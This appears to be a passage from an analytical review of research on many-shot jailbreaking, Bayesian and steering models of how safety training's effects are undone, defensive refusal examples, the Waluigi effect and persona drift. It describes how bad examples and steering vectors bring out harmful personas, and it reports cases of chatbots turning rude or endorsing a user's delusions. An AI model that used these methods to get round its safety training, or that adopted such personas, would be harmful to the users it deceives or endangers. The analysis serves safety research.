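These averages combine datasets with very different errors. On the personality tests, the Bayesian law's error for the largest Llama model was at most 0.015. On the harmful requests, its error ranged from 0.19 to 1.21 across the seven models and averaged 0.62, so a typical error was more than half the average probability. The other formulas had similar errors, which suggests that much of the error was scatter that no smooth curve could fit. The researchers also measured only the probability of a fixed compliant opening, and a model that starts to comply may still not give a harmful answer.

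Arora and colleagues write in their abstract that Bayesian scaling laws "accurately predict" the conditions under which suppressed behaviours come back. But the errors for real models come from fits to whole curves, so they show how well the law describes data it has already used, not whether a few examples are enough to forecast the effect of hundreds. The discussion section is more careful, concluding that a Bayesian reading is compatible with how real models behave but not claiming to have proved it, because other formulas fit equally well. The law has had some predictive success on GINC, both in its parameters and in forecasts from very little data. On real models, it has so far only redescribed a curve that Anil and colleagues had already published.

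### Did training change only the prior?

The law's parameters could still be useful if they showed what safety training does to a model. Arora and colleagues conclude that this training lowers the prior of a harmful behaviour but leaves the model just as able to learn it from examples. If so, safety training could only delay the behaviour's return.

They tested this on GINC with supervised fine-tuning, training the models further on text from just one of the five sources. After enough fine-tuning, the fitted prior shifted abruptly to that source, and larger models needed more fine-tuning to reach this point. Small amounts of fine-tuning changed the prior a great deal but had little effect on the fitted probabilities of examples from each source. Larger amounts also changed those probabilities for the other sources.

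Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another, did not fit the claim. It lowered the probabilities of examples from all five sources, including the favoured one. The method rewards a larger gap between the preferred and rejected answers, which can grow while both become less likely. All four formulas fitted worse as this training went on.

Arora and colleagues tested a real case by comparing Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. The fitted prior of the unsafe behaviours fell, but with enough examples their posterior still approached its maximum. The researchers took this as further evidence that instruction tuning changes only the prior, but the other fitted parameters also changed. P⁺ has two values for each personality test because the researchers fitted answers showing the trait separately from answers showing its opposite.

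| Dataset | K before | K after | P⁺ before | P⁺ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.62, 0.61 | 1.00, 0.99 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.62, 0.53 | 1.00, 0.98 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61, 0.63 | 1.00, 0.99 |

P⁺ is the level that the curve approaches after many examples. For harmful requests it fell by more than half, so even a model that assigned the task a probability of 1 would give the compliant opening much less often than before. On the personality tests, K fell by a factor of 2.4 to 4.2. These estimates are rough, because the parameters can compensate for one another and the fits for harmful requests were poor, but they do not support the claim that only the prior changed.

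These results do not clearly support the conjecture of Wolf and colleagues either. If safety training made each bad example stronger evidence for the bad author, the curve should become steeper, but Anil and colleagues saw no change in slope. K rose for harmful requests and fell for the personality tests, though the evidence per example depends on the ratio of P⁺ to P⁻ as well as on K.

### Other ways to get a power law

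In a mixture of two authors, once the bad author dominates and P⁺ is close to 1, each further example shrinks −log p by a constant factor. This exponential decay is much faster than a power law, so the mixture does not by itself produce a power law.

Averaging over requests can turn exponential decay into a power law. Suppose −log p for each request falls as e^(−bn), with b spread evenly between 0 and 1 across requests. When n is large, the average is close to 1/n, a power law, because it comes mostly from the few requests with very small b. At n = 100 the average is about 0.01, while −log p for a request with b = 0.5 is about 10⁻²².

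*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this effect for repeated attempts at the same task. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − q)ᵏ, which falls exponentially. The paper confirmed this for individual mathematics problems and individual harmful requests, although the averages over many of them followed power laws. It proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of success rates near zero is proportional to q^(b−1). This also explained why the average success rate against Llama 3 8B rose faster than a power law. Every request in the set eventually succeeded against that model, so there was no group of very hard requests.

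The model does not change between independent attempts, so this power law involves no learning or inference. It applies to examples in a prompt only by analogy, but it shows that the shape of an average curve can reveal little about what produced it. Researchers could learn more from curves for single requests, because Bayes' rule with two authors implies a sharp change there, while a true power law does not.

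Bayesian inference can also produce a power law without averaging over requests of unequal difficulty, if there are many possible sources instead of two. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) shows this for coins that can have any bias. After n flips, the ideal predictor's extra loss over a predictor that knows the bias falls as 1/n, and transformers trained on many coins followed the same pattern. So we can't tell from a power law alone whether a model is doing Bayesian inference.

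*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) had already reported this pattern for ordinary text, where a model's loss appeared to fall as a power law with a token's position in the context. It suggested that this might be due to long-range correlations in language or some general feature of the networks and their training. Training curves can be misleading in a similar way. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026), a smooth average loss on a synthetic task came from items that the network learned at different times, starting with the easy ones.

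Prompt length may also matter in itself. *LongSafety* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the accompanying text on a related topic grew longer. GPT-4o's safety dropped sharply with the first 500 words and then hardly changed. Adding examples also lengthens the prompt, so an experiment needs a comparison with harmless examples of the same length to show that the whole effect comes from the examples' content.

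Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, proposed that reading an example temporarily shifts a model's internal state, roughly as a fine-tuning step on that example would. They recorded the states of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for the same harmful request preceded by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 bad examples. As the number of examples grew, the states moved steadily from the region of harmful requests to that of harmless ones.

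A gradual change of belief could produce the same result, so this measurement is not evidence for optimisation over inference. The mathematical argument is also too weak to support the paper's claim of equivalence. Its central formula defines the new state as the result of a training step and then approximates it, which assumes much of what the argument is supposed to show. The formula also averages the steps across examples, so adding more examples of the same kind would not enlarge the shift unless the step size grew as well. The argument therefore doesn't explain why the shift grows with the number of examples, which is the effect in question.

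### Training that flattens the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery tested directly whether training can change the slope. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 items. Some were long prompts full of bad examples, followed by an appropriate reply from the model. Others were ordinary conversations and number sequences, which they included to preserve the model's normal abilities.

On prompts with examples of insults, the slope changed from −0.013 to 0.001, so further examples no longer made an insult more likely. The slope also became flat or slightly positive on two of three sets of harmful requests, and stayed negative but less steep on the third. On the longest insult prompts, two other language models rated 3–4% of replies as appropriate before training and 97–100% after. On the longest prompts for the three sets of harmful requests, the share rose from 54–79% to 96–99%.

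The model could still learn a new task from examples, and its score on a conversation test fell only slightly, from 7.9 to 7.7 out of 10. But when the judges compared ordinary conversations side by side, they usually preferred the original model.

This result contradicts any general claim that safety training can only move the start of the curve. Ackerman and Panickssery think their training generalised better because it covered more than one prompt format. They tested at most 48 examples on one small model with a context window of 8,192 tokens, so the curve might still change in much longer prompts. They consider this unlikely, since Anil and colleagues saw no change of slope on larger models as the number of examples rose into the hundreds.

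The mixture can fit a flat curve if training creates an author who stays well behaved after a long run of bad examples. Each bad example then provides almost no evidence against that author. Wolf and colleagues' theorem excludes this case by assumption. Nobody had used the mixture to predict which kinds of training would have this effect.

### Protective examples

Under the simple Bayesian law, one refusal example offsets a fixed number of bad examples, wherever it appears in the prompt. Chen and colleagues in effect tested this by adding one refused request to long prompts for Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that still succeeded.

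| Position of the refusal | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 74.8 |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| Among the bad examples | 42.5 | 51.2 |
| End, after the request | 4.2 | 4.5 |

If a refusal and a bad example carry similar amounts of evidence, the law implies roughly the small effect seen with the refusal at the start, but not the large effect seen with it at the end. Treating a refusal as exceptionally strong evidence doesn't explain the difference, because it should then have had a large effect at the start too. Enough bad examples should also eventually have outweighed a refusal at the end, but the success rate stayed at about 4% or lower as the number of bad examples rose from 32 to 256.

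A Bayesian who gives recent evidence more weight would predict the direction of the effect correctly. Gupta and colleagues found strong discounting of older evidence when the same Llama model predicted coin flips. But if a model discounted nearly everything except the last few examples, hundreds of them would work no better than a handful. The success rate for Qwen2.5-7B without the defence instead rose from 22.0% with 32 examples to 39.5% with 256. (Another part of the paper lists 39.5% as the result for 32 examples, so the example counts are uncertain.) The optimisation account does not clearly do better, because the formula Chen and colleagues use to motivate their defence adds the shifts from the bad examples and the refusal, so their order makes no difference.

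Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, used the latent-concept model of Xie and colleagues to predict how examples of refusals affect a language model's safety. They expected the examples to make the model safer when the developer's instructions describe it as a safe assistant, because the examples would strengthen that role. When the instructions describe safe answering as a task, they expected the examples to draw attention away from the instructions and make the model less safe.

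With the role description, three examples of refusals raised the share of safe replies on AdvBench for three of the four models that answered without a separate reasoning stage. The change averaged +2.2 percentage points across the four. For the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B, the share fell by 13.2 points. Across all four of the paper's datasets, and with this model included, the change averaged −0.9 points, with a standard deviation of 5.4. With the task description, refusals lowered the share on AdvBench for three of the four non-reasoning models, by up to 13.6 points.

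Wang and colleagues present these results as confirming their theory, but the evidence for its Bayesian part is weak. Example refusals should favour a safe assistant under either description, so Bayes' rule does not explain why they lowered safety under one of them. That half of the prediction comes from the attention argument, and without a way to calculate which effect is larger, the two together could explain a change in either direction. Examples of harmless questions and answers also raised safety slightly under the role description, although they contain little evidence about how an assistant treats harmful requests. The experiments did not test the theory's more specific prediction, that the benefit should grow with the number of protective examples, because they always used three.

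## Prompting and activation steering as one change of belief

Examples in a prompt can bring back a suppressed behaviour without changing a model's weights. Activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state while it runs, can do the same. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (posted November 2025, revised March 2026), Eric Bigelow, Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues proposed that both methods change the log-odds that the model gives to a latent concept such as a persona. In their account, examples add evidence and steering shifts the prior. Their formula, which has four constants, gives the probability of a behaviour for any combination of examples and steering.

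### From contrasting examples to a change of prior

At each layer, a transformer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. To make a steering vector for psychopathy, the researchers used yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say certain things. They ran the model on questions followed by the answer a psychopath would give and on questions followed by the opposite answer, and recorded one layer's activations at the last token. The steering vector, d, is the average for the first set minus the average for the second. To steer the model, they added m·d to that layer's activations while it answered new questions. The strength m can be negative, which steers the model away from the persona.

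The argument that this shifts the log-odds by a constant rests on the linear representation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, the activations v are a weighted sum of directions, one for each concept, and these directions are nearly perpendicular to one another. A simple classifier can then read off the log-odds of a concept as w·v + c, where w points along the concept's direction and c is a constant. Adding m·d to v gives

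w·(v + m·d) + c = (w·v + c) + m·(w·d)

The last term does not contain v, so it is the same for every text. Each unit of steering adds w·d, which we call a, to the log-odds. When a = 1, each unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7, however likely the persona was before. Because the directions are nearly perpendicular, steering should also barely change other concepts.

Steering adds a term that does not depend on the text, so Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues treat that term as part of the prior. The algebra doesn't require this reading, because a vector that made one answer more likely regardless of what the model had inferred about the persona would add the same kind of term.

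### Discounted evidence and the crossover

The complete formula is

log-odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

Here N is the number of examples, b is the log of the prior odds without steering, and γ is the evidence from the first example. The probability of the persona's answer is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)).

The researchers multiplied N by a discount, N^(−α), because the straight line of the two-author mixture does not produce the power law that Anil and colleagues had measured. If α were zero, the formula would reduce to that line, and every example would add the same amount of evidence, as Bayes' rule implies for independent examples. With α = 0.5, the hundredth example adds only about a twentieth as much evidence as the first.

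The researchers derived the form of the discount by assuming the power law. Suppose the model's loss on the nth example exceeds its lowest possible level by A/n^α. The total excess over N examples is then about A·N^(1−α)/(1−α), while the total for a Bayesian who gives every example equal weight grows in proportion to N. Dividing the first total by the second gives γ·N^(−α), with γ = A/(1−α). The discount's form therefore comes from earlier measurements rather than from Bayes' rule, and the researchers fitted α and γ to their own data. Wurgaft and colleagues had taken the same step for the amount of training data, and the new paper applied it to examples in a prompt.

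Without steering, once the persona dominates, −log p is roughly e^(−b − γ·N^(1−α)). This still falls faster than any power law, so the result doesn't quite match the power law it started from. The discount is therefore better understood as a flexible way to bend the straight line than as something the theory implies. It differs from the short memory that Gupta and colleagues found with coin flips, because the total evidence grows without limit as long as α is below 1, so enough examples can still overcome any prior.

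The persona becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero. Setting the formula to zero and solving for N gives the crossover:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

This applies when a·m + b is negative. Otherwise the persona is at least as likely as not before any examples.

If a = 1, b = −4, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, the exponent is 2 and N* without steering is (4/0.5)² = 64 examples. Steering towards the persona with m = 1 lowers N* to (3/0.5)² = 36, and steering away with m = −1 raises it to (5/0.5)² = 100. The table shows the probability of the persona's answer.

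| Examples | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| 16 | 4.7% | 12% | 27% |
| 36 | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| 64 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 100 | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 144 | 73% | 88% | 95% |

Because of the discount, the number of examples that a unit of steering replaces depends on the starting value of m. Going from m = −1 to 0 replaces 36 examples, and going from 0 to 1 replaces 28. With α = 0 and the other constants unchanged, the crossovers would be at 10, 8 and 6 examples, so each step would replace two.

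On a chart of steering strength against number of examples, the crossovers form a line that the researchers call a phase boundary. They warn that a small change in either quantity near this line could suddenly change a model's behaviour. The constants determine how sudden the change is. In the table, without steering, the probability rises from 12% at 16 examples to 88% at 144, so a developer who tested at several prompt lengths would notice the rise before it was complete.

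### Tests on five personas

The formula predicts that the probability of the behaviour follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against N^(1−α) with steering held fixed, and another when plotted against steering strength with the number of examples held fixed. It also predicts that the two effects add in log-odds, so a single set of constants should give the crossover point at every steering strength.

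Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues tested these predictions on five personas: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning. For each persona, they gave the model 1,000 statements and asked whether it would say each one. The persona's answer was yes for only half of the statements, so a general tendency to agree could not be mistaken for adopting the persona.

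The main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers tested 25 example counts, from 0 to 128, and 33 steering strengths, from −10 to 10. For each combination, they averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 randomly chosen prompts. They steered at the layer where a preliminary search had found the strongest effect, which was layer 12 in this model.

They fitted the four constants separately for each persona and model, using 725 averages from 29 of the steering strengths. To check the fit, they repeatedly left out three neighbouring strengths and predicted their results from the rest. For Llama, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98, averaged over the five personas, and the correlation for the crossovers was 0.97. The corresponding correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.97 for both in Gemma-2-9B.

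The formula also fitted Llama-3.1-70B, with a correlation of 0.98, although this larger model adopted the personas after only a few examples. The correlation was 0.96 on flipped sentiment labels, where the model had to choose among three answers, and 0.87 for traits the model already tended to express, such as an interest in science.

### How hard the test was

The third prediction counts most in the toy model's favour. It requires the lines for different steering strengths to be parallel on a chart of log-odds against N^(1−α). If steering had made the language model more responsive to examples, the lines would have had different slopes, and four constants could not have fitted them. The claim that the effects of steering and examples add together was new, and it held approximately in models from three developers. The first prediction was much safer, because the researchers already knew from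 Anil and colleagues how behaviour changes with the number of examples.

The held-out data made the test easier than the correlations suggest. Most of the steering strengths were only 0.1 apart, so when the researchers left out 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, for example, they still had the results for 0.2 and 0.6. Almost any smooth surface would fill such a gap well. The formula also gives no forecast for a new persona or model until someone has measured enough combinations to refit all four constants. A harder test would fit the constants with few examples and predict the effect of many, or reuse some of one persona's constants for another.

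A high correlation also doesn't rule out other formulas. The models adopted most of these personas after relatively few examples. Much of the data therefore lies on a plateau near 100%, where any S-shaped curve would fit. The researchers did not compare their formula with a rival. One possible rival replaces γ·N^(1−α) with γ·log(N + 1). It has one fewer constant, keeps the effects of examples and steering additive, and produces a true power law once the persona dominates.

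Fitting averages is also a problem because averaging over prompts that respond at different speeds can make the curve more gradual, just as averaging over requests can produce a power law. The fitted formula may therefore include a discount that no single prompt has. The researchers note that the formula describes averages better than raw data, and compare this with findings that groups of people can reason better than individuals.

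Averages may hide differences in steering too. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that steering at standard strengths hardly moved the log-odds for about a quarter of the prompts it evaluated. Scaling the vector up enough to move them often made the text incoherent or off topic. A constant shift would have changed the log-odds by the same amount for every prompt.

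The formula also failed under strong steering in the persona experiments. It implies that the probability approaches 0% or 100% as steering gets stronger, but the measured probability drifted back to 50%, even in prompts with many examples. The researchers therefore limited their main analysis to strengths at which behaviour changed steadily, between −3 and 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two personas. These limits came from the measurements, so a developer could not have worked them out beforehand.

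Steering had no clear effect on another model, phi-4-mini-instruct. The paper suggests that this model may represent beliefs non-linearly, that the method may have produced a poor steering vector, or that the model may not represent the concept. Any of these may be true, but together they would explain almost any failure of steering, so a negative result on a new model would be hard to count against the theory.

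One of their side experiments bears on whether examples and steering act on the same internal quantity. The researchers built new steering vectors from questions preceded by one or more examples of the persona. After a single example, the vector pointed in a markedly different direction from the original. The new vectors also had a weaker effect when scaled to the original's length, and the researchers could not explain why. If a persona had one fixed direction, a few examples should not have changed it so much. The effects of examples and steering can add up in the model's answers even if they come from different processes inside it.

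### Later tests and rival accounts

Like *Belief Dynamics*, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derived a linear effect of steering on log-odds, but it used a simplified model of a network and didn't assume beliefs or priors. In that derivation, steering multiplies the probability of each possible next token by an exponential function of the steering strength. The factor is larger for tokens that are more common in texts showing the concept than in the contrasting texts. The second prediction therefore doesn't favour the Bayesian account over this one.

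Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) came closest to an independent test in *Same Answer, Different Future*, which used coin tosses. They made a vector from the difference between a model's activations after records of tosses with 75% heads and after records with 25% heads. They added this vector at every position in the text, as in the persona experiments, and measured how far it shifted the log-odds of heads as the model read new tosses.

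In Llama-3.1-8B the shift stayed constant, as the formula implies. In Qwen3.8-27B it grew with the number of new tosses. In Qwen3-8B it was zero before any new tosses and between 1.0 and 2.3 after them. The vector also lowered the measured response of Qwen3-8B's predictions to the new tosses from 0.67 to 0.10. A constant shift can cause some of this drop, because probabilities change less near 0 or 1. But a shift of 2.3 from even odds would reduce the response only about threefold.

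Even the constant shift in Llama supports the formula more than its interpretation, because a shift that stays the same looks more like a fixed push towards one answer than a changed prior. For a coin with an unknown bias, the effect of a changed prior should fade as tosses accumulate. For example, a prior of six imaginary heads and two imaginary tails gives heads a 75% chance at first, but only 58% after eight real heads and eight real tails, and the log-odds fall from 1.1 to 0.34.

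Li and colleagues also added the vector only once, at the end of the existing record of tosses, and then gave the model sixteen more. The formula does not cover this case because it assumes that steering continues throughout. At most 12% of the vector's effect remained in Llama-3.1-8B and at most 24% in Qwen3-8B, compared with over 40% of a real record's effect. The vector's effect persisted through a neutral passage of the same length, so the new tosses caused the loss. In Qwen3.8-27B, between 34% and 61% of the vector's effect remained, a larger share than for a real record.

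The same experiments showed that how strongly examples affect a model depends on their format as well as their number. Across nine models, a written-out record of 64 tosses had as much weight as 20 to 53 new tosses, while a summary of the same counts had as much as 9 to 151. Sixteen new tosses had no effect on Llama-3.1-8B when they continued the line of the old record, but they did when they began a new line. Constants fitted to one prompt format may therefore be wrong for another.

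Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a rival account in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*. They argue that steering vectors often reflect which answer the model already prefers, so the same vector can push different texts in different ways. They built a vector from the difference between correct and wrong answers and added it to Gemma-3-4B on questions about social bias and safety. Steering favoured whichever answer the model had initially preferred, even when that answer was wrong.

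In the simplest version of this account, steering multiplies the log-odds instead of adding to them. A factor of 1.5 turns log-odds of 1 and −1 into 1.5 and −1.5, while a constant shift of 0.5 turns them into 1.5 and −0.5. The persona experiments do not fit this version, because steering towards a persona raised its probability whether it was below or above one half. But the results of Yu and colleagues show that vectors made from contrasting answers do not always produce a constant shift. A vector for correctness may work differently from one for a persona, and neither theory provides a way to predict which way a given vector will work.

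Researchers have also questioned the assumption of separate, straight directions. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, several of whom also developed the formula, gave Llama-3.2-1B sequences of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The activations for different averages lay along a curve. When the researchers steered in a straight line from an average of 300 towards 700 and stopped at 500, the model's predictions became too widely spread. Steering along the curve kept the spread much closer to the right value. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a model towards sadness also changed its belief in anger, although the formula assumes that concepts don't interfere. These results limit the formula mainly for quantities with many possible values and for related concepts, since the persona tests covered only whether a persona was present or absent.

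The idea that prompts and steering vectors are interchangeable has already influenced training methods. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) added traits such as overconfidence to a small part of Llama-3.1-8B's training data. During training, they used either a prompt or a steering vector to produce the trait, so that the weights would change less. Both methods substantially reduced the trait in the finished model, though the amount varied by trait. This supports the rough equivalence of prompting and steering but does not test the formula's curve.

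Constants measured in conversation also may not apply to agents, which use tools over many turns. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) notes that researchers calibrate steering almost entirely on single-turn chat. It criticises describing the difference between the two settings by a single ratio of effects, measured at one steering strength. Such a ratio can mislead because the effect of steering depends on where a behaviour starts on the S-shaped curve. With a = 1, a unit of steering adds 23 percentage points to a behaviour that starts at 50%, but only 3 points to one that starts at 1.8%. The measured effects in chat and agents could therefore differ by a factor of nearly eight even if a were the same for both.

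## The Waluigi effect: do simulated characters turn into their opposites?

People usually use prompts and steering vectors to produce a persona they have chosen. In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Cleo Nardo (2023) argued that choosing a persona also inadvertently brings in its opposite. The name comes from Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's video games.

Nardo's example is a prompt in which a character called Bob agrees that croissants are terrible. Bob may really hate croissants, or he may love them but live in a country that bans them and be hiding his views from the police. Both stories fit the text, so a model that works as a mixture of characters has to give some weight to each.

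Nardo gave three reasons to expect a hidden opposite. Rules tend to appear where people break them, so a forum notice forbidding talk of pink elephants suggests that somebody there talks about them. Once a description sets out a character's traits, specifying the opposite character takes little extra information. And stories tend to pair heroes with villains who have the reverse traits, as *101 Dalmatians* does with the dog-loving couple and Cruella de Vil.

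The post combines three claims that need separate evidence:

- Training or prompting a model towards a trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out.
- Conversations eventually collapse into the bad character and stay there.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback fails to remove hidden bad characters and may make the problem worse.

### Is the opposite easier to reach?

Suppose that of every 10,000 characters a model might write, 10 sincerely hate croissants, one only pretends to, and the rest show no dislike of them. Suppose also that each hater or pretender is 1,000 times as likely as any other character to produce an anti-croissant prompt. The prompt raises the pretender's weight from 0.01% to 4.8%. Nardo measured how hard a character is to reach as −log₂ of its weight, which for the pretender falls from 13.3 bits to 4.4.

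The prompt makes the hidden opposite much more likely, but it also makes characters who sincerely hate croissants more likely, and they still outnumber the hidden opposite ten to one. If half of the other characters would praise croissants when asked, the prompt also lowers the chance of praise from about 50% to at most 29%. A commenter on the forum similarly argued that training ChatGPT to be nice had made mean behaviour rarer, and therefore more remarkable when someone managed to bring it out.

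A direct test would train copies of a model on a trait and measure whether they need more or less prompting than an untrained copy to show the opposite. The experiments on safety training come close to this, and they mostly suggest that training makes the opposite behaviour harder to prompt. The Llama 2 chat model resisted bad text for longer than its base model, despite the fivefold rise in distinguishability, and Ackerman and Panickssery's training made insults harder to bring out with examples.

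Training may still make persona prompts affect models more strongly. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) reports that the average effect of personas on answers after training was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its size in the base model, and that the effects generally kept the same direction. Larger effects could make it easier for a user to get a bad persona by asking for one, but they don't mean that asking for a good persona produces its opposite.

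### One-way collapse in its own toy model

Nardo argued that the mixture should collapse to the bad character because only the good one can be ruled out. A good character never acts badly, so one bad line removes it permanently, but no good line removes a bad character, since it can act well for a while. Every turn carries some chance of a bad line, so a long enough conversation should eliminate the good character.

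A small example shows why the conclusion does not follow. Suppose a hidden bad character has a prior of 10% and behaves badly with probability 0.2 on each turn, while the good character never does. The chance of bad behaviour on the first turn is 2%, and seeing it would raise the bad character's weight to 100%. A first turn without bad behaviour would lower the weight to 0.08/0.98, or about 8.16%. The expected weight after the first turn is 0.02 × 100% + 0.98 × 8.16%, which is still 10%, as the martingale property requires.

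| Turns so far | Chance of at least one slip | Weight on the bad character after only quiet turns | Chance of a slip on the next turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 3.5% | 0.70% |
| 10 | 8.9% | 1.2% | 0.24% |
| 20 | 9.9% | 0.13% | 0.03% |

In the long run, the weight on the bad character ends at either 0% or 100%. Its average stays at 10%, so the chance of final collapse is also 10%, the same as the prior. The risk of collapse starts at 2% per turn but falls with each quiet turn, because a quiet turn is 1.25 times as likely under the good character. If the risk had stayed at 2%, the chance of collapse within 100 turns would have been 87%.

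Nardo linked the argument to the asymmetry of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. That asymmetry is real, but it concerns how quickly a reader can tell which character is writing. A single slip identifies the bad character, whereas each turn by the good character adds only log 1.25, or 0.22, units of evidence that it is good. This difference in speed doesn't make the bad character more likely to be there in the first place.

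Commenters on the forum raised the same objection. In one commenter's example, the good character always writes "A", and the bad one writes "A" or "B" with equal probability. If the two characters start out equally likely, the chance of ever seeing a "B" is 50%. Another commenter reached the same figure for a perfect Bayesian, and Nardo then agreed that the original argument was "sloppy".

### What could restore the collapse

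The calculation assumes that the whole conversation is sampled from an exact mixture and that the mixture's probabilities are not altered before sampling. Real chatbots may not meet these conditions.

Users write half of the conversation, and the martingale property does not apply to the words they choose. Two user sentences that are each three times as likely in a story about a secret rebel as in one about the good character would raise the bad character's weight from 10% to 50%, which would also raise the chance of collapse. Nardo explained many jailbreaks this way. But users can also write text that favours the good character, so in this explanation collapse depends on what the user writes.

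Several commenters proposed a more general repair, which is to limit the model's memory. If a model can read only the last 20 turns, the bad character's weight in the example can't fall below 0.13%. Once the weight reaches that minimum, a slip takes about 3,900 turns on average, so one is certain to happen eventually. If the bad character stays openly bad after the slip, the conversation never returns to the good character. Nardo accepted this argument but added that conversations could also get stuck in other states, such as repeating one word forever.

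The model can't return to good behaviour in this example only because the example assumes that a good character never behaves badly. If a good character behaves badly on 1% of turns, one bad turn raises the bad character's weight from 10% to 69%, and about 14 turns without bad behaviour bring it back to 10%. Commenters noted that fiction is full of gruff characters with kind hearts and villains who reform. Nardo replied that such double agents probably have little weight and would still be deceptive.

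Sampling can matter even more. Many programs apply a "temperature", a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before each draw. If each turn in the example is treated as a single draw, a temperature of 2 raises the chance of eventual collapse from 10% to about 74%, while a temperature of 0.5 lowers it to about 0.1%. Collapse could therefore be common in practice even though the mixture alone doesn't predict it.

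### Sydney and the case against human feedback

Nardo's main evidence for collapse was Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023. In a list of conversations in which it misbehaved, Nardo saw it switch from polite to rude but never back.

Examples of conversations that went wrong don't show how often this happens. One commenter found that Bing sometimes returned to ordinary replies and needed more prompting to misbehave again. The commenter also pointed out that the user in the *Avatar* conversation had not tried to steer Bing back. Others reported that ChatGPT returned to its usual manner soon after a successful jailbreak.

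The argument about human feedback was that training cannot remove hidden bad characters, because they give the answers that raters want. In the mixture model, this holds only for characters that never reveal themselves during training. They earn the same rewards as the good character, so their weight relative to it stays the same, while characters that do reveal themselves lose weight. Training could therefore leave the best-hidden characters in place, but the argument doesn't show that they would become more common relative to the good character.

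Nardo also cited Perez and colleagues' finding that undesired behaviours increased with more of this training. A commenter replied that most of those tests asked for single yes-or-no answers, so they could not show whether a conversation would collapse. The training had also made the models' answers more agreeable and less psychopathic, as its designers would have wanted. Some commenters suspected that Sydney had received little or no training of this kind, in which case its rudeness was not evidence that such training does harm.

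Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, later proved a theorem about a hidden opposite. They combined personas by multiplying their probabilities instead of averaging them:

P(o) = (1/Z) · ∏ Pᵢ(o)^βᵢ

Here o is an outcome, βᵢ is the weight of persona i, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the good persona's weight rises by δ, while the model's log-probabilities may change by at most ε overall. If only one persona opposes the good one, and none of the others loses weight, the opposing persona's weight must rise by at least about

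(δ·L² − ε·L) / C

L measures how strongly the good persona favours some outcomes over others, and C measures how strongly the bad persona opposes the good one. With δ = 0.1 and L = C = 2, the bad persona must gain at least 0.15 if ε is 0.05, but the theorem no longer guarantees any gain once ε reaches 0.2.

The theorem follows mostly from its limit on how much the output can change. If the good persona's influence grows and the output has to stay almost the same, something else must offset it. Training that succeeds in changing behaviour may well exceed this limit. The two extra weights also largely cancel out, so the theorem doesn't show that bad behaviour becomes more likely. Lee and colleagues also proved that bringing out the bad persona and then suppressing it can reduce bad outcomes more than strengthening the good persona alone. They call their personas "heuristic names" for parts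 of the mathematical model, which need not correspond to anything identifiable in a real network.

### Which conversations drift from the Assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how far Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B moved from their default character during conversations. They had each model play 275 roles, using five instructions and 240 questions to generate 1,200 answers per role. For each role, they averaged the model's activations over the answers that expressed it well enough. The Assistant Axis runs from the average activations for the fully played roles to those for the model's ordinary answers.

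The far end of this axis has characters such as ghosts, hermits and bards, not an evil version of the Assistant. Strong steering in that direction often produced mystical or theatrical prose. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but playing the demon led to more harmful answers.

Lu and colleagues had another language model play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas, and repeated the experiment with three different models as the user. Coding and writing conversations kept all three target models close to the Assistant. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical conversations about AI moved them much further away. In one example, Qwen gradually began to endorse a simulated user's delusions about AI consciousness.

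Lu and colleagues then tried to predict a reply's position on the axis from the user's latest message. Across 15,000 messages, the message's content explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. If each message added a fixed amount of evidence to a running total, its content should have predicted the movement better than the position. The results look more like a model responding to its current topic than one gradually getting stuck in a different character. They don't rule out some persistence, because successive messages in a conversation are often about the same topic.

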